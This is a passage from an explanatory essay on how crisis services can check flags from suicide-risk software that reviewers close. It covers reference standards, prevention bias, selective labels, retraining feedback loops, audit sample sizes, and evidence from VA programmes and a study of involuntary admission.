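Several features of the hotline made the errors easier to catch. The wrong values were in the model's inputs, and workers could look up the right ones in the county's records. They also had the details of the call and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A specialist reviewing a message the software has misread has no correct value to look up, and one trained after the software arrived may never have practised without it. The study measured errors against the correctly calculated score, which can itself be wrong about a child.

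De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found too much trust in software in diagnostic tasks, where the truth can be known at the time, and too much distrust of its forecasts of what people will do. If crisis flags follow the same pattern, reviewers would be too ready to accept the label on a message and too ready to ignore a score based on records. Services would then need to encourage reviewers to disagree more often with the labels and less often with the scores.

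### The objection to risk categories

British health authorities object to basing care on predictions, whether from software or a clinician's checklist. In its 2022 guideline, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using prediction tools for people who have self-harmed. It also rejects using low, medium and high risk categories to decide who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that NHS England has since repeated the advice on prediction tools in its own guidance.

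Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue for this position in *Pokorny's complaint*. They cite a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients rated low risk. A hospital that reserved its best care for the high-risk group would have given most of it to patients who did not die by suicide. Nielssen and colleagues propose that services define good care and try to give it to every patient.

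Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that NICE relied on a review of only two studies. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that the critics' objections are to categories, which discard information. A model can report a probability instead, and a service can choose a lower threshold for a phone call than for a hospital admission.

Much of the objection doesn't apply to a flag that only prompts a conversation, because unflagged patients keep the care they already had. Also, a hospital can realistically aim to give good care to everyone who arrives after self-harm, but a service with 100,000 chat messages a month and a few crisis specialists can't, because the specialists have to choose which messages to read first.

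The objection is harder to answer when a clinician closes a flag because the patient seems low risk. She is then using a risk category to withhold a response, and the emergency department results suggest that her categorisation may be little better than chance. A specific finding, such as the patient's own explanation of the message or a colleague's confirmation that he is already in hospital, gives her a much better reason to close the flag.

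## Checking closed flags against later suicide attempts and deaths

Even a clinician with a specific reason for closing a flag can be wrong. To find out how often this happens, a service has to compare its closed flags with a reference standard, and the number of mistakes it finds depends heavily on the standard.

### Four reference standards

Suppose the clinician on duty closes the night-shift worker's flag because his record shows weeks of talk about quitting. A colleague rereads the message and agrees with her. A week later, the worker tells his therapist that he had thought about killing himself that night. He does not attempt suicide in the next 90 days and is alive a year later.

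| Reference standard | Result for his flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer's label | False positive | Both reviewers read the same ambiguous words |
| Suicidal thoughts he discloses | True positive | Someone has to ask, and he has to answer honestly |
| A recorded attempt within 90 days | False positive | Records miss some attempts, and a crisis can pass without one |
| Death by suicide within a year | False positive | Deaths are too rare to test most decisions |

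A clinician can also be right to close a flag that the 90-day standard counts as true. Another patient might be in no danger on the night of his message, lose his job six weeks later and attempt suicide two weeks after that. A longer follow-up period captures more attempts, but more of them have nothing to do with the original message.

A patient's honest disclosure comes closest to showing whether they were in danger that night. A later suicide attempt is harder to dispute, but the absence of one proves little. On the Vanderbilt figures, even a patient who reports suicidal intent may have only about a 4.5% risk of an attempt within 30 days. More than 95 in 100 such patients would make no attempt in that time, yet few clinicians would call their flags false.

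The choice of standard also matters in survey data. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, used answers from 11,369 Norwegian adolescents to build a model to identify those who had already attempted suicide. Two years later, the false positives, whom the model had flagged although they had reported no attempt, were between 3 and 7 times as likely to report a first attempt as those it had correctly not flagged. The ratio was highest at the strictest cutoff.

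Haghish and colleagues argue that such false positives are better seen as "true alarms". That term is fair for a prevention programme but too strong for crisis triage. Only about 2% of the adolescents reported a first attempt at the second survey, so even at seven times the usual risk, most of the false positives reported none. A raised risk over two years is also not evidence that they were in danger on the day of the first survey.

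Hospital records miss some suicide attempts and wrongly record others. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which 85% of diagnostic codes for a suicide attempt were correct, as were 96% of codes for suicidal thoughts. Those percentages don't cover attempts that were never coded because the person told nobody or went to another hospital. Deaths are better recorded, but they are so rare that a service relying on them alone would learn almost nothing about most of the flags it closed. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, put the risk of suicide below 1% in most populations.

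### Attempts that a response prevents

Effective help can also make correct flags look like false positives. Suppose a service flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 would attempt suicide without help. It responds to all of them and prevents 40 of the attempts. The records then show 60 attempts, and the 40 people whose attempts it prevented look like false positives. The model's PPV appears to fall from 10% to 6%, although it flagged the same people.

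In general,

apparent PPV = true PPV × (1 − share of attempts prevented)

If an analyst knew that the response prevents 40% of attempts, they could divide 6% by 0.6 to get the true figure of 10%. But the share prevented is usually unknown, and it is harder to estimate than the figure it would correct.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* how clinicians who respond to a model's predictions can change the outcomes it was built to predict. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the same point. Developers fit a model to patients whose care it did not influence, so its predictions can become wrong once clinicians act on them.

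The change can also make a harmful response look like a success. The table adds 9,000 unflagged people to the example, 90 of whom attempt suicide whatever the service does. It compares a useless response, a helpful one, and one that frightens or humiliates people so badly that it causes 40 extra attempts. For a model with a single cutoff, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Effect of the response | Attempts among 1,000 flagged people | Apparent PPV | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent AUC |
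|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 53% | 0.72 |
| Prevents 40 attempts | 60 | 6% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Causes 40 attempts | 140 | 14% | 61% | 0.76 |

A manager who judged the software by these accuracy figures would keep it in the service that harmed people and might remove it from the one that helped them.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this result. In one of their examples, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted survival. The patients it turns away have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. They die sooner without it, so the model separates short from long survival even better than before.

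They also prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. If 10% of flagged people attempted suicide before a service began responding to flags and 10% still do, the model is well calibrated, but the responses have not reduced the rate of attempts.

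The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Crisis services have never worked like that, because clinicians were already helping some patients. Accuracy can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a change in who uses the service. So an analyst shouldn't take falling accuracy as proof that a response works or that the model has failed.

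### Comparing closed flags with pursued ones

The same problem affects any comparison between the flags that reviewers close and those they pursue. Suppose they close 500 of the 1,000 flags, and 20 of the 100 people who would attempt suicide without help are in the closed group. Without help, the attempt rate would be 16% in the pursued group and 4% in the closed group, so the reviewers have sorted people fairly well. If help then prevents 40 of the 80 attempts in the pursued group, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. If it prevents 60, both rates are 4%, and the reviewers appear to have no skill.

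Researchers call this kind of evidence selective labels, because an outcome is visible only after some of the possible decisions. Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have missed his trial or committed another crime if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his work advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the software's judgement only when a loan officer had approved the loan, because only then did the company learn whether the borrower repaid.

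Closed flags give a crisis triage service cleaner evidence than pursued flags of how much danger flagged patients are in without help, provided that someone looks up what happened to them. The service left these patients alone, so later records show what happened without a response. When the service pursues a flag, nobody can see what would have happened if it had done nothing.

The opposite is true of disclosed suicidal thoughts. Staff who pursue a flag usually talk to the person, but once a flag is closed, often nobody asks about suicidal thoughts. This causes verification bias, which arises when people with one test result are more likely than others to get the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example from cancer screening whose numbers fit flag review equally well.

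Suppose reviewers pursue 100 of 500 flags and talk to 75 of those people, 50 of whom are in crisis. They close the other 400, but the service later happens to speak to 40 of those people and learns that 5 had been in crisis. Reviewers pursued 50 of the 55 known crises, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the people spoken to are typical of their groups, 50 of the 400 closed flags and about 67 of the 100 pursued flags were crises. Reviewers would then have caught 67 of 117, or 57%.

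This correction is unreliable when only a handful of missed cases are found, even in a large study. If the 40 conversations had included one crisis instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which about 10% got the definitive check. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, even excluding the most extreme 5%.

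The correction also assumes that the 40 people were typical, but a service is more likely to hear again from someone who writes a second desperate message or turns up in hospital. Scaling up from those people would make reviewers look worse than they are.

Using different standards for different groups, as the Cerebral team did for flagged and unflagged messages, creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a better test than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the bias from mixed standards can go in either direction, so each service has to work out the direction for its own data.

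### Retraining on closed flags

A service that retrains its software on these records can build the reviewers' mistakes into the model. Suppose 100 flagged messages in a month contain the words "I'm done", and 30 come from people in crisis. Hurried reviewers mark 20 of the 30 as false alarms, leaving only 10 labeled as crises. A model retrained on those labels will score the words much lower. If the new scores fall below the cutoff, the next month's messages with those words will not be flagged for a specialist to read, and the service will collect no labels that could correct the error.

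Retraining on attempts instead of labels doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier example, help reduced the attempt rate among flagged people from 10% to 6%. A model retrained on that record would estimate their risk at 6%. If the service flagged only people with an estimated risk above 8%, it would stop flagging them, the help would stop, and the rate would go back to 10%.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body for patients above 10%, so they withhold it. The patient dies, and when developers retrain the model, similar patients appear even less likely to survive.

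Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated hospitals that acted on a model's predictions, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. I.M. Matters (2023) reports that the models trained on data from those hospitals did worse than the original in each scenario. The researchers recommend recording how and when predictions influence care, because most of the proposed remedies need that information. For crisis flags, the record would need to show whether anyone contacted the person and what they did.

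Leaving the closed flags out of the training data would create a different error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on cases with visible outcomes estimates something narrower than its developers intended. If a service trained a model only on disclosures from people it had contacted, the model would estimate who is in crisis among those a reviewer was already worried about, and it could be badly wrong about everyone else.

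That paper proposes relying on human judgement where experts are very confident and on observed outcomes elsewhere. In later simulations with selective labels, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* found that this kind of combination beat the alternatives except in its known failure mode. The idea is attractive for messages that every reviewer would close, such as a request to move an appointment. But it is risky for a phrase that reviewers consistently misread, because their agreement would make the error look like reliable evidence.

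### How many closed flags to check

A service can estimate its error rate by having an auditor recheck a random sample of closed flags. Suppose the auditor rechecks 270 and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^270, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.1%. The service can therefore be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 1.1%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. When a sample of *n* contains no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, which here is 3 ÷ 270, or 1.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the rule when a side effect never appears in a trial.

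The rule doesn't account for how well the auditor looked, a point that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises about any report of zero events. If she would notice only 80% of the mistakes, the limit rises to about 1.4%. Even 1.1% may be too high. Cerebral's October figures imply roughly 270 false flags in the month. If its specialists closed that many flags with an error rate of 1.1%, they would wrongly close the flags of about three people in crisis each month.

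Checking closures against later attempts takes far longer. If 1 in 1,000 closed cases is followed by an attempt, a service needs 10,000 closures to expect ten attempts, which takes just over three years at 270 closures a month. Even with ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. A service that checked only one month's closures would have a 76% chance of finding no attempts at the 1 in 1,000 rate, so finding none would be little reassurance.

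Comparing reviewers requires even more data. If attempts followed 2 per 1,000 of one reviewer's closures and 1 per 1,000 of another's, a service would need about 23,500 closures from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a combined 270 closures a month, the two reviewers would take more than 14 years to reach that number. If deaths followed 1 in 10,000 closures, the service would expect only ten deaths in about 31 years at the same pace.

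Some attempts would occur even if every flag were closed correctly, since people who were safe at the time can become suicidal later. Services therefore need to compare the rate of attempts after closure with the rate among similar patients who never had a flag. They could collect enough closures sooner by pooling their data. Ten services of Cerebral's size would reach 10,000 closures in under four months, plus the follow-up period, if they agreed on what counts as a closure.

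### The Veterans Affairs linkage study

The VA is one of the few organisations that can follow so many people. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, linked 269,374 clinical evaluations of 153,736 patients to death certificates. The evaluations took place between November 2019 and December 2020, soon after the VA introduced a standard form for them. Clinicians used the form to record suicidal thoughts, behaviour, warning signs and protective factors, and to rate acute and chronic risk.

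The table gives hazard ratios for some of the findings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time during follow-up, patients with the finding were dying by suicide at twice the rate of similar patients without it.

| Finding in the evaluation | Suicide within 30 days | Suicide within 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 3.14 (1.51–6.54) | 1.63 (1.20–2.21) |
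| Preparations for an attempt | 2.15 (1.27–3.62) | 1.56 (1.09–2.23) |
| Past psychiatric hospital stay | 1.63 (1.02–2.61) | 1.68 (1.32–2.13) |
| Anger | 0.50 (0.30–0.85) | 0.56 (0.44–0.71) |

Suicidal thoughts were a much stronger sign of danger over a month than over a year, while a past hospital stay mattered about equally over both. This matches the Vanderbilt data, in which patients' answers predicted attempts best in the short term. But the 30-day estimate for suicidal thoughts is very imprecise, even with more than 250,000 evaluations, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5.

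Clinicians' own ratings predicted suicide deaths only modestly. Compared with patients rated low, the hazard ratio for suicide within a year was 1.39 for intermediate acute risk, 1.34 for intermediate chronic risk and 1.74 for high chronic risk. Saulnier and colleagues adjusted these ratios for other factors, so the ratios understate the ratings' accuracy if clinicians based their ratings mainly on the patients' answers.

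The study doesn't list a rating of high acute risk as associated with a raised risk of suicide. This doesn't mean that patients with that rating were safe. Clinicians presumably gave them the most help, and if it was effective, it would have prevented some of the deaths that the rating predicted. The group may also have been too small for a clear result.

Anger probably doesn't protect anyone from suicide. If staff sent angry patients for evaluation on weaker grounds than calm ones, the angry patients would have been at lower risk to begin with. A hospital that closed flags because patients sounded angry would be misusing the result.

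The study began with clinicians' evaluations rather than automated flags, so it doesn't measure how often anyone closed a flag by mistake. It does show that the linkage is possible when an organisation knows its patients' identities and has access to death records. A telehealth company would have to get records from many hospitals and states, and a text line may not have the texter's name.

### Study designs that avoid these problems

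A service can avoid part of the prevention problem by testing a model before anyone acts on it. Walsh and colleagues describe silent running, in which the model scores patients in the live system but shows nobody an alert. The scores can't influence care, although ordinary care will still prevent some attempts. After the outcomes are recorded, reviewers who haven't seen them could read the stored flags and decide which they would have closed.

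Those reviewers couldn't telephone the patient, so the test would cover only judgement from the record. Silent running is also much easier to defend for record-based scores than for messages, because a patient still gets his usual care if a hospital hides a 3% estimate, but may get no care if a service hides his message about dying tonight.

When the software is already in use, a blind second review is quicker. An auditor mixes randomly chosen closed flags with pursued ones, removes the first reviewer's decisions and gives the flags to a second reviewer. The pursued flags are included because a reviewer who knew that every case had been closed would expect to find them harmless. The second reviewer will also make mistakes. If 5 of 270 closures were real errors, and she caught all 5 but wrongly objected to 5% of the rest, about 13 of her 18 objections would be wrong. Someone else has to settle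 each disagreement, ideally with information from the person who was flagged.

Comparing patients just above and just below the cutoff can show whether flags affect later suicide attempts. Patients who score 1.9% and 2.1% have almost the same risk, but at Vanderbilt's cutoff of 2% only the second group gets a flag. If nothing else changes at 2%, a difference in later attempts is probably due to the flag. The result applies only to patients near the cutoff, though. If 2% of patients just below it attempted suicide and a flag reduced that by a quarter, a study would need about 11,000 patients on each side to detect the difference. Vanderbilt's trial had 596 flagged visits in six months.

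A service can also compare reviewers who close flags at different rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on studies of judges, who receive similar cases more or less at random but differ in how lenient they are. Suppose two crisis specialists each receive 1,000 comparable flags, each for a different person. One closes 400, and 58 of the 1,000 people later attempt suicide. The other closes 600, and 62 people do. The 200 extra closures are associated with 4 more attempts, or 2 per 100. This estimates how many attempts a response would have prevented in the borderline cases, which is what a service most needs to know about them. The comparison fails if the more lenient specialist also works the night shift, when the messages are more serious.

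D'Amour explains how trials in which only some reviewers have AI assistance can be used to estimate the difference in how well the two groups classify people, even though researchers see each person's outcome only under the decision that was made. The method assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how the reviewer reached it. In crisis work, that assumption would fail if clinicians who had seen a flag spoke to their patients differently from clinicians who had decided to call on their own.

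Such a trial can't show exactly how software would perform alone. Suppose reviewers followed up on 100 flags that a new model would have closed, and 8 of the people flagged attempted suicide despite the help. If help never causes an attempt, at least 8 people would have attempted suicide had all 100 flags been closed, but the data give no useful upper limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise finds that researchers can only give a range when human decision-makers see information missing from the records, as a clinician who has just spoken to the patient always does.

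Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test of a model's safety. Some clinicians get the model and others don't, and researchers compare the average outcomes of all their patients. Because the comparison includes everyone, researchers don't need to know which flags were false or which attempts the clinicians prevented. But the trial measures the whole system, so a service can't learn from it whether poor results came from the software, the closures or the response.

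To test closures directly, a service could randomly choose one closed flag in five and have someone send the person a short message asking how they are. Nobody would lose any care, and the sample wouldn't depend on who wrote again. At 270 closures a month, the service would contact 270 people in five months. But some people won't reply, and those in the most danger may be the least likely to. If only 160 answered and none disclosed a crisis, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of missed crises at 1.9% for people who reply. That limit wouldn't apply to the other 110.

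## Whether acting on flags prevents suicide or does harm

The harm of wrongly closing a flag depends on what the response would have achieved. The mistake may result in a death if a phone call would have prevented a suicide attempt, but it does no harm if the call would have changed nothing. Some responses leave people worse off than no response.

### REACH VET and suicide attempts

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021) tested whether the VA's monthly list of high-risk patients improved their outcomes. It covered 173,313 people. A simple comparison of patients before and after joining the list would have overstated the programme's benefit. Recent attempts and emergency visits raise a patient's score, so people tend to join the list when they are at their worst and improve afterwards, whatever the VA does.

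The researchers used a triple-difference design to remove this effect. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients who would have been on the list. In each period they also followed patients just below the threshold, whom the programme did not contact. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before they reached their risk tier to the six months after.

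| | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before REACH VET (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| Difference between periods | | | −2 points |

Attempts in the top tier fell by 7 percentage points even without the programme. Subtracting the change in the next tier accounts for anything that affected all high-risk patients in those years, and subtracting the earlier gap of 4 points accounts for the top tier's usual tendency to improve more. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of the programme.

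Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). The National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* reports this as a "5% reduction". This means that 5 fewer patients in every 100 had a recorded attempt, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the number of attempts fell by 5%.

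The smaller estimate is safer to rely on. A person's sex and age hardly change over a year, so adjusting for them should barely affect a comparison of changes in the same people. The difference between 2 percentage points and 5 probably comes from the type of model used for the adjusted figure. Even 2 points would be a large benefit, equal to about 800 fewer patients with a recorded attempt among the 40,816 who joined the list over 22 months.

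After adjustment, the programme was also associated with about one extra completed outpatient appointment for every three listed patients over six months, and with 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients. Emergency visits and missed appointments fell slightly. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

The programme modestly increased safety planning. Among listed patients with no plan in the previous two years, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% before the programme. The share in the next tier hardly changed. Fewer than half of all patients in the study lacked a recent plan, so the programme probably added a new plan for only 1 or 2 of every 100 people on the list. New plans alone are therefore unlikely to explain the fall in attempts. The evaluation could not test the calls, plans and appointments separately.

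The design cannot rule out some other change between the two periods that helped the top 0.1% more than the patients just below them. Before patients joined the list, small differences in trend remained for every outcome except appointments. The data on attempts are also weak because they came from staff reports, which McCarthy notes identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care. Staff may miss many attempts too. Closer attention to listed patients probably led staff to record more of their attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

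### REACH VET and deaths

The evaluation found no reduction in suicide deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 listed patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients (0.25%) before the programme. With so few deaths, the evaluation could have detected only a large effect.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, extended the analysis to patients who joined the list up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years. They compared the suicide rate in the top tier with the rate in the next tier, then checked whether that ratio had changed since the programme began. A fall would suggest that the programme prevented suicides. Over 12 months, for example, the top tier's rate was 1.34 times the next tier's before the programme and 1.68 times with it, a rise by a factor of 1.25.

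| Follow-up | Change in the ratio of suicide rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83–1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94–1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |

None of these results differs clearly from 1. The 12-month interval is compatible with a reduction of at most about 6%, and the 24-month interval with one of up to about a third. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. A benefit of that size would still matter, since it would mean about 11 fewer suicides in six months among the 40,816 patients in the first evaluation.

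Recorded attempts fell but deaths didn't. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die, who are more often male and tend to be older and in worse physical health than people who survive an attempt. An equally good explanation is that there were too few deaths to detect a change. The fall in attempts may also be partly an artefact of recording, since attempt counts depend on VA staff reports and death certificates don't. REACH VET probably improved patients' care and may have prevented attempts, but its effect on deaths is unknown. Both studies predate the model that the VA adopted in June 2025.

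### Mandated case review for patients on opioids

A randomised trial at the VA's 140 medical centres provides stronger evidence, but it concerns a broader set of risks than suicide alone. The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient taking prescribed opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. In 2018 the VA required teams of clinicians to review the care of every patient in the top 1% of risk. It later widened the rule to the top 5%, and a random draw determined whether each centre did so in February or August 2019.

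Among patients who fell between the two cutoffs, the trial compared 11,845 at centres that had widened the rule with 32,197 at centres that had not. After adjustment, the odds of dying from any cause within about four months were 22% lower under the wider rule (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%).

The unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 6.9% with the wider rule and 6.7% without it. A trial of this kind needs adjustment because the centres changed over at different times and death rates vary over the year. But the benefit appears only in the adjusted model, and the researchers added death as an exploratory outcome after the trial had started.

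The effect is also surprisingly large for the amount of reviewing done. Clinicians documented a review for about 30% of patients under the wider rule and 4% of the others. If the extra reviews produced the whole effect, every 100 of them would have prevented more than 5 deaths in a group where fewer than 7 would otherwise have died, which is hard to believe. The high-risk label may have changed the care of patients who never had a formal review, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

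The trial is weak evidence about suicide. Suicide-related events did not differ significantly after adjustment, and the mortality result combined deaths from all causes, so it could reflect a fall in accidental overdoses or in deaths from physical illness.

A later analysis of the same trial found that mandated review raised the odds of death among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87), according to AHRQ's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), a summary from the US government's health-care quality agency. The increase was greater among patients whose opioid prescriptions had stopped. That group included anyone who died before they could renew a prescription, so this result calls for particular caution. Rastegar, a physician who commented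 on the study, suggests that clinicians may have cut or stopped opioids too quickly and given patients too little support.

If he is right, the same rule could have protected some patients and endangered others, depending on what clinicians did after the review. A crisis service that counts only how many flags its staff acted on would miss this difference.

### Involuntary admission when doctors disagree

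The most forceful response to a flag can lead to involuntary hospitalization. Admitted patients are usually in more danger than those doctors release, so comparing the two groups can't show the effect of admission. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem in a study of 16,630 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They were aged 18 to 64, and emergency doctors were evaluating them for involuntary admission for the first time.

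Doctors in these hospitals generally take the most urgent case on the list when they become free, so chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. Doctors differ widely in how often they admit patients. Those near the lenient end admitted about 64%, and those near the strict end admitted 93%.

The study uses the same logic as the earlier comparison of crisis specialists who close flags at different rates. In an example with invented death counts, 12 of every 1,000 patients who see the lenient doctor die by suicide or overdose within three months, compared with 15 of every 1,000 who see the strict one. The strict doctor's 290 extra admissions are associated with 3 extra deaths, or about 1 death per 100 extra admissions. The study compared doctors working in the same hospital at the same time of day and in the same month. Patients' characteristics predicted whether a doctor admitted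 them, but not whether they saw a strict doctor, which supports the claim that assignment was close to random.

Among patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release, about 1.1% of those released died by suicide or overdose within three months. Admission nearly doubled this risk, raising it by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.4), though the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. Admission also raised the chance of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%.

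The rise of 0.98 points in deaths that the paper reports is the effect of being admitted. One sentence in the paper instead links it to a difference of 10 percentage points in doctors' strictness, but the paper's own table implies a rise of about 0.08 points for that difference.

These "judgement calls" made up an estimated 43% of the people evaluated. The result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, and Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* against concluding that all involuntary admissions do more harm than good. Allegheny County's doctors admitted 78% of the people they evaluated. In a place that admits a much smaller share, the borderline patients would probably be in greater danger and might benefit from admission.

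The method assumes that the evaluating doctor affects a patient's later risk only through the decision to admit. This is plausible for admitted patients, because a different team treats them on the ward, but less certain for those sent home. A doctor who releases more people may also be better at calming them or arranging outpatient care, and the study would then wrongly attribute some of the difference in patients' outcomes between doctors to admission. The estimate also combines suicides with overdoses, many of which may be accidental, so the effect on suicide alone is unknown. This is a preliminary working paper, and the analysis should be repeated in other counties before its figures are treated as settled.

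Even so, the burden of proof has shifted. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a Californian study of people who came to emergency departments after self-harm (Goldman-Mellor et al., 2022). It found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk".

Admission may do part of its harm by disrupting patients' lives. It reduced judgement-call patients' earnings by about $1,100 in the quarter after the evaluation. Among those who hadn't stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year, it raised the share using one in the following month by 1.5 percentage points. Emanuel and colleagues found no increase in outpatient care afterwards. They also considered whether patients lost their tolerance to drugs in hospital and then overdosed at home. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the extra deaths built up over several months and the increase was clear among people with no diagnosed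 substance problem.

### Police visits, trust and disclosure

Few people in the Allegheny study came to a doctor's attention through software. Relatives reported nearly half of them, and police officers referred more than a fifth. The results still matter to a reviewer considering whether to escalate a flag, because she doesn't control what happens next. Police usually take the person to the emergency department, and nearly four in five evaluations in this county ended in admission. If the clinician on duty had the night-shift worker brought in for an evaluation there, she would start a process that usually ends in a locked ward, even if she only wanted someone to check on him.

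Emanuel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of being brought in for evaluation from the effect of admission. When a relative or friend asks for an evaluation, a county official decides by phone whether it should go ahead. The officials receive calls at random, and some approve 73% of requests while others approve 95%. People whose cases went to more permissive officials did not have significantly more deaths or violent charges. The estimates pointed towards harm but were very imprecise, so the trip to hospital could be harmful, harmless or somewhat helpful. The study does not show that a police visit protects anyone, and such visits carry the risks of arrest and injury already described.

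A forced response can also damage the relationships that would help in the next crisis. *Involuntary Hospitalization* (Speaking of Suicide, 2013), an article for therapists, presents a scenario in which a client warns that she will quit therapy for good if her therapist has her admitted. It argues that only a very high risk of death within minutes or hours justifies overruling her. This is a professional opinion, but some research supports the concern. In a study by Jordan and McNiel (2020), cited by Emanuel and colleagues, patients who felt coerced during admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. The coercion may not have caused the attempts, however, because people in greater danger may also face more coercion.

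Lost trust would make later flags harder to review. In the Vanderbilt data, a denial of suicidal thoughts lowered the odds of an attempt to about a third, because patients had denied them before only 31% of attempts. If fear of admission doubled that share to 62%, a denial would lower the odds only to about two thirds, and clinicians would learn much less from asking flagged patients about suicide. A needless admission can therefore also harm people who were never admitted but have heard what happened.

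### How sure to be before each response

The earlier calculation for a police visit assumed that a visit always averts the harm when the crisis is real. None of the evidence supports that assumption for any response. If *L* is the harm of a crisis that gets no response, *e* the share of that harm the response prevents, and *H* the harm it does to someone who was not in crisis, a response is worthwhile when

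*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *e* × *L*)

The less a response helps, the more certain a reviewer has to be before using it. The table sets *L* at 100 and keeps the earlier assumption that a needless police visit is half as bad as a missed crisis. The other inputs are invented to show how the threshold changes.

| Response | Harm if needless | Share of harm prevented in a real crisis | Probability of a crisis needed |
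|---|---|---|---|
| Short call | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Call with a safety plan and an appointment | 2 | 20% | 9% |
| Police visit | 50 | 100% | 33% |
| Police visit | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Police visit | 50 | 25% | 67% |

Calling someone who is unlikely to be in crisis can be worthwhile even if calls rarely prevent attempts, because a needless call does so little harm. Outreach combined with an offer of more care has the best support, but that evidence comes from the REACH VET evaluation and covers only recorded attempts. The evaluation also can't show how much a call or a safety plan achieves alone. Still, a reviewer who is unsure whether a message reflects a real crisis has good reason to contact the person without waiting to be more confident.

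Before sending police, she should believe a crisis is more likely than not, unless she has good evidence that visits prevent most of the harm. She also needs to compare a visit with a call, which the formula doesn't do. If the night-shift worker would answer his phone, sending police adds danger and gains very little. If he has said he is about to act and nobody can reach him, a visit may be the only response left.

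Involuntary admission has no row because the Allegheny results suggest that, for judgement calls, *e* may be zero or negative. In that case, no probability of a crisis would be high enough to justify admission. Nearly 60% of the judgement-call patients had reportedly attempted suicide, yet admission still seems to have made things worse on average. A doctor considering it therefore needs evidence that the patient is in danger and will be safer in hospital than with any help available outside.

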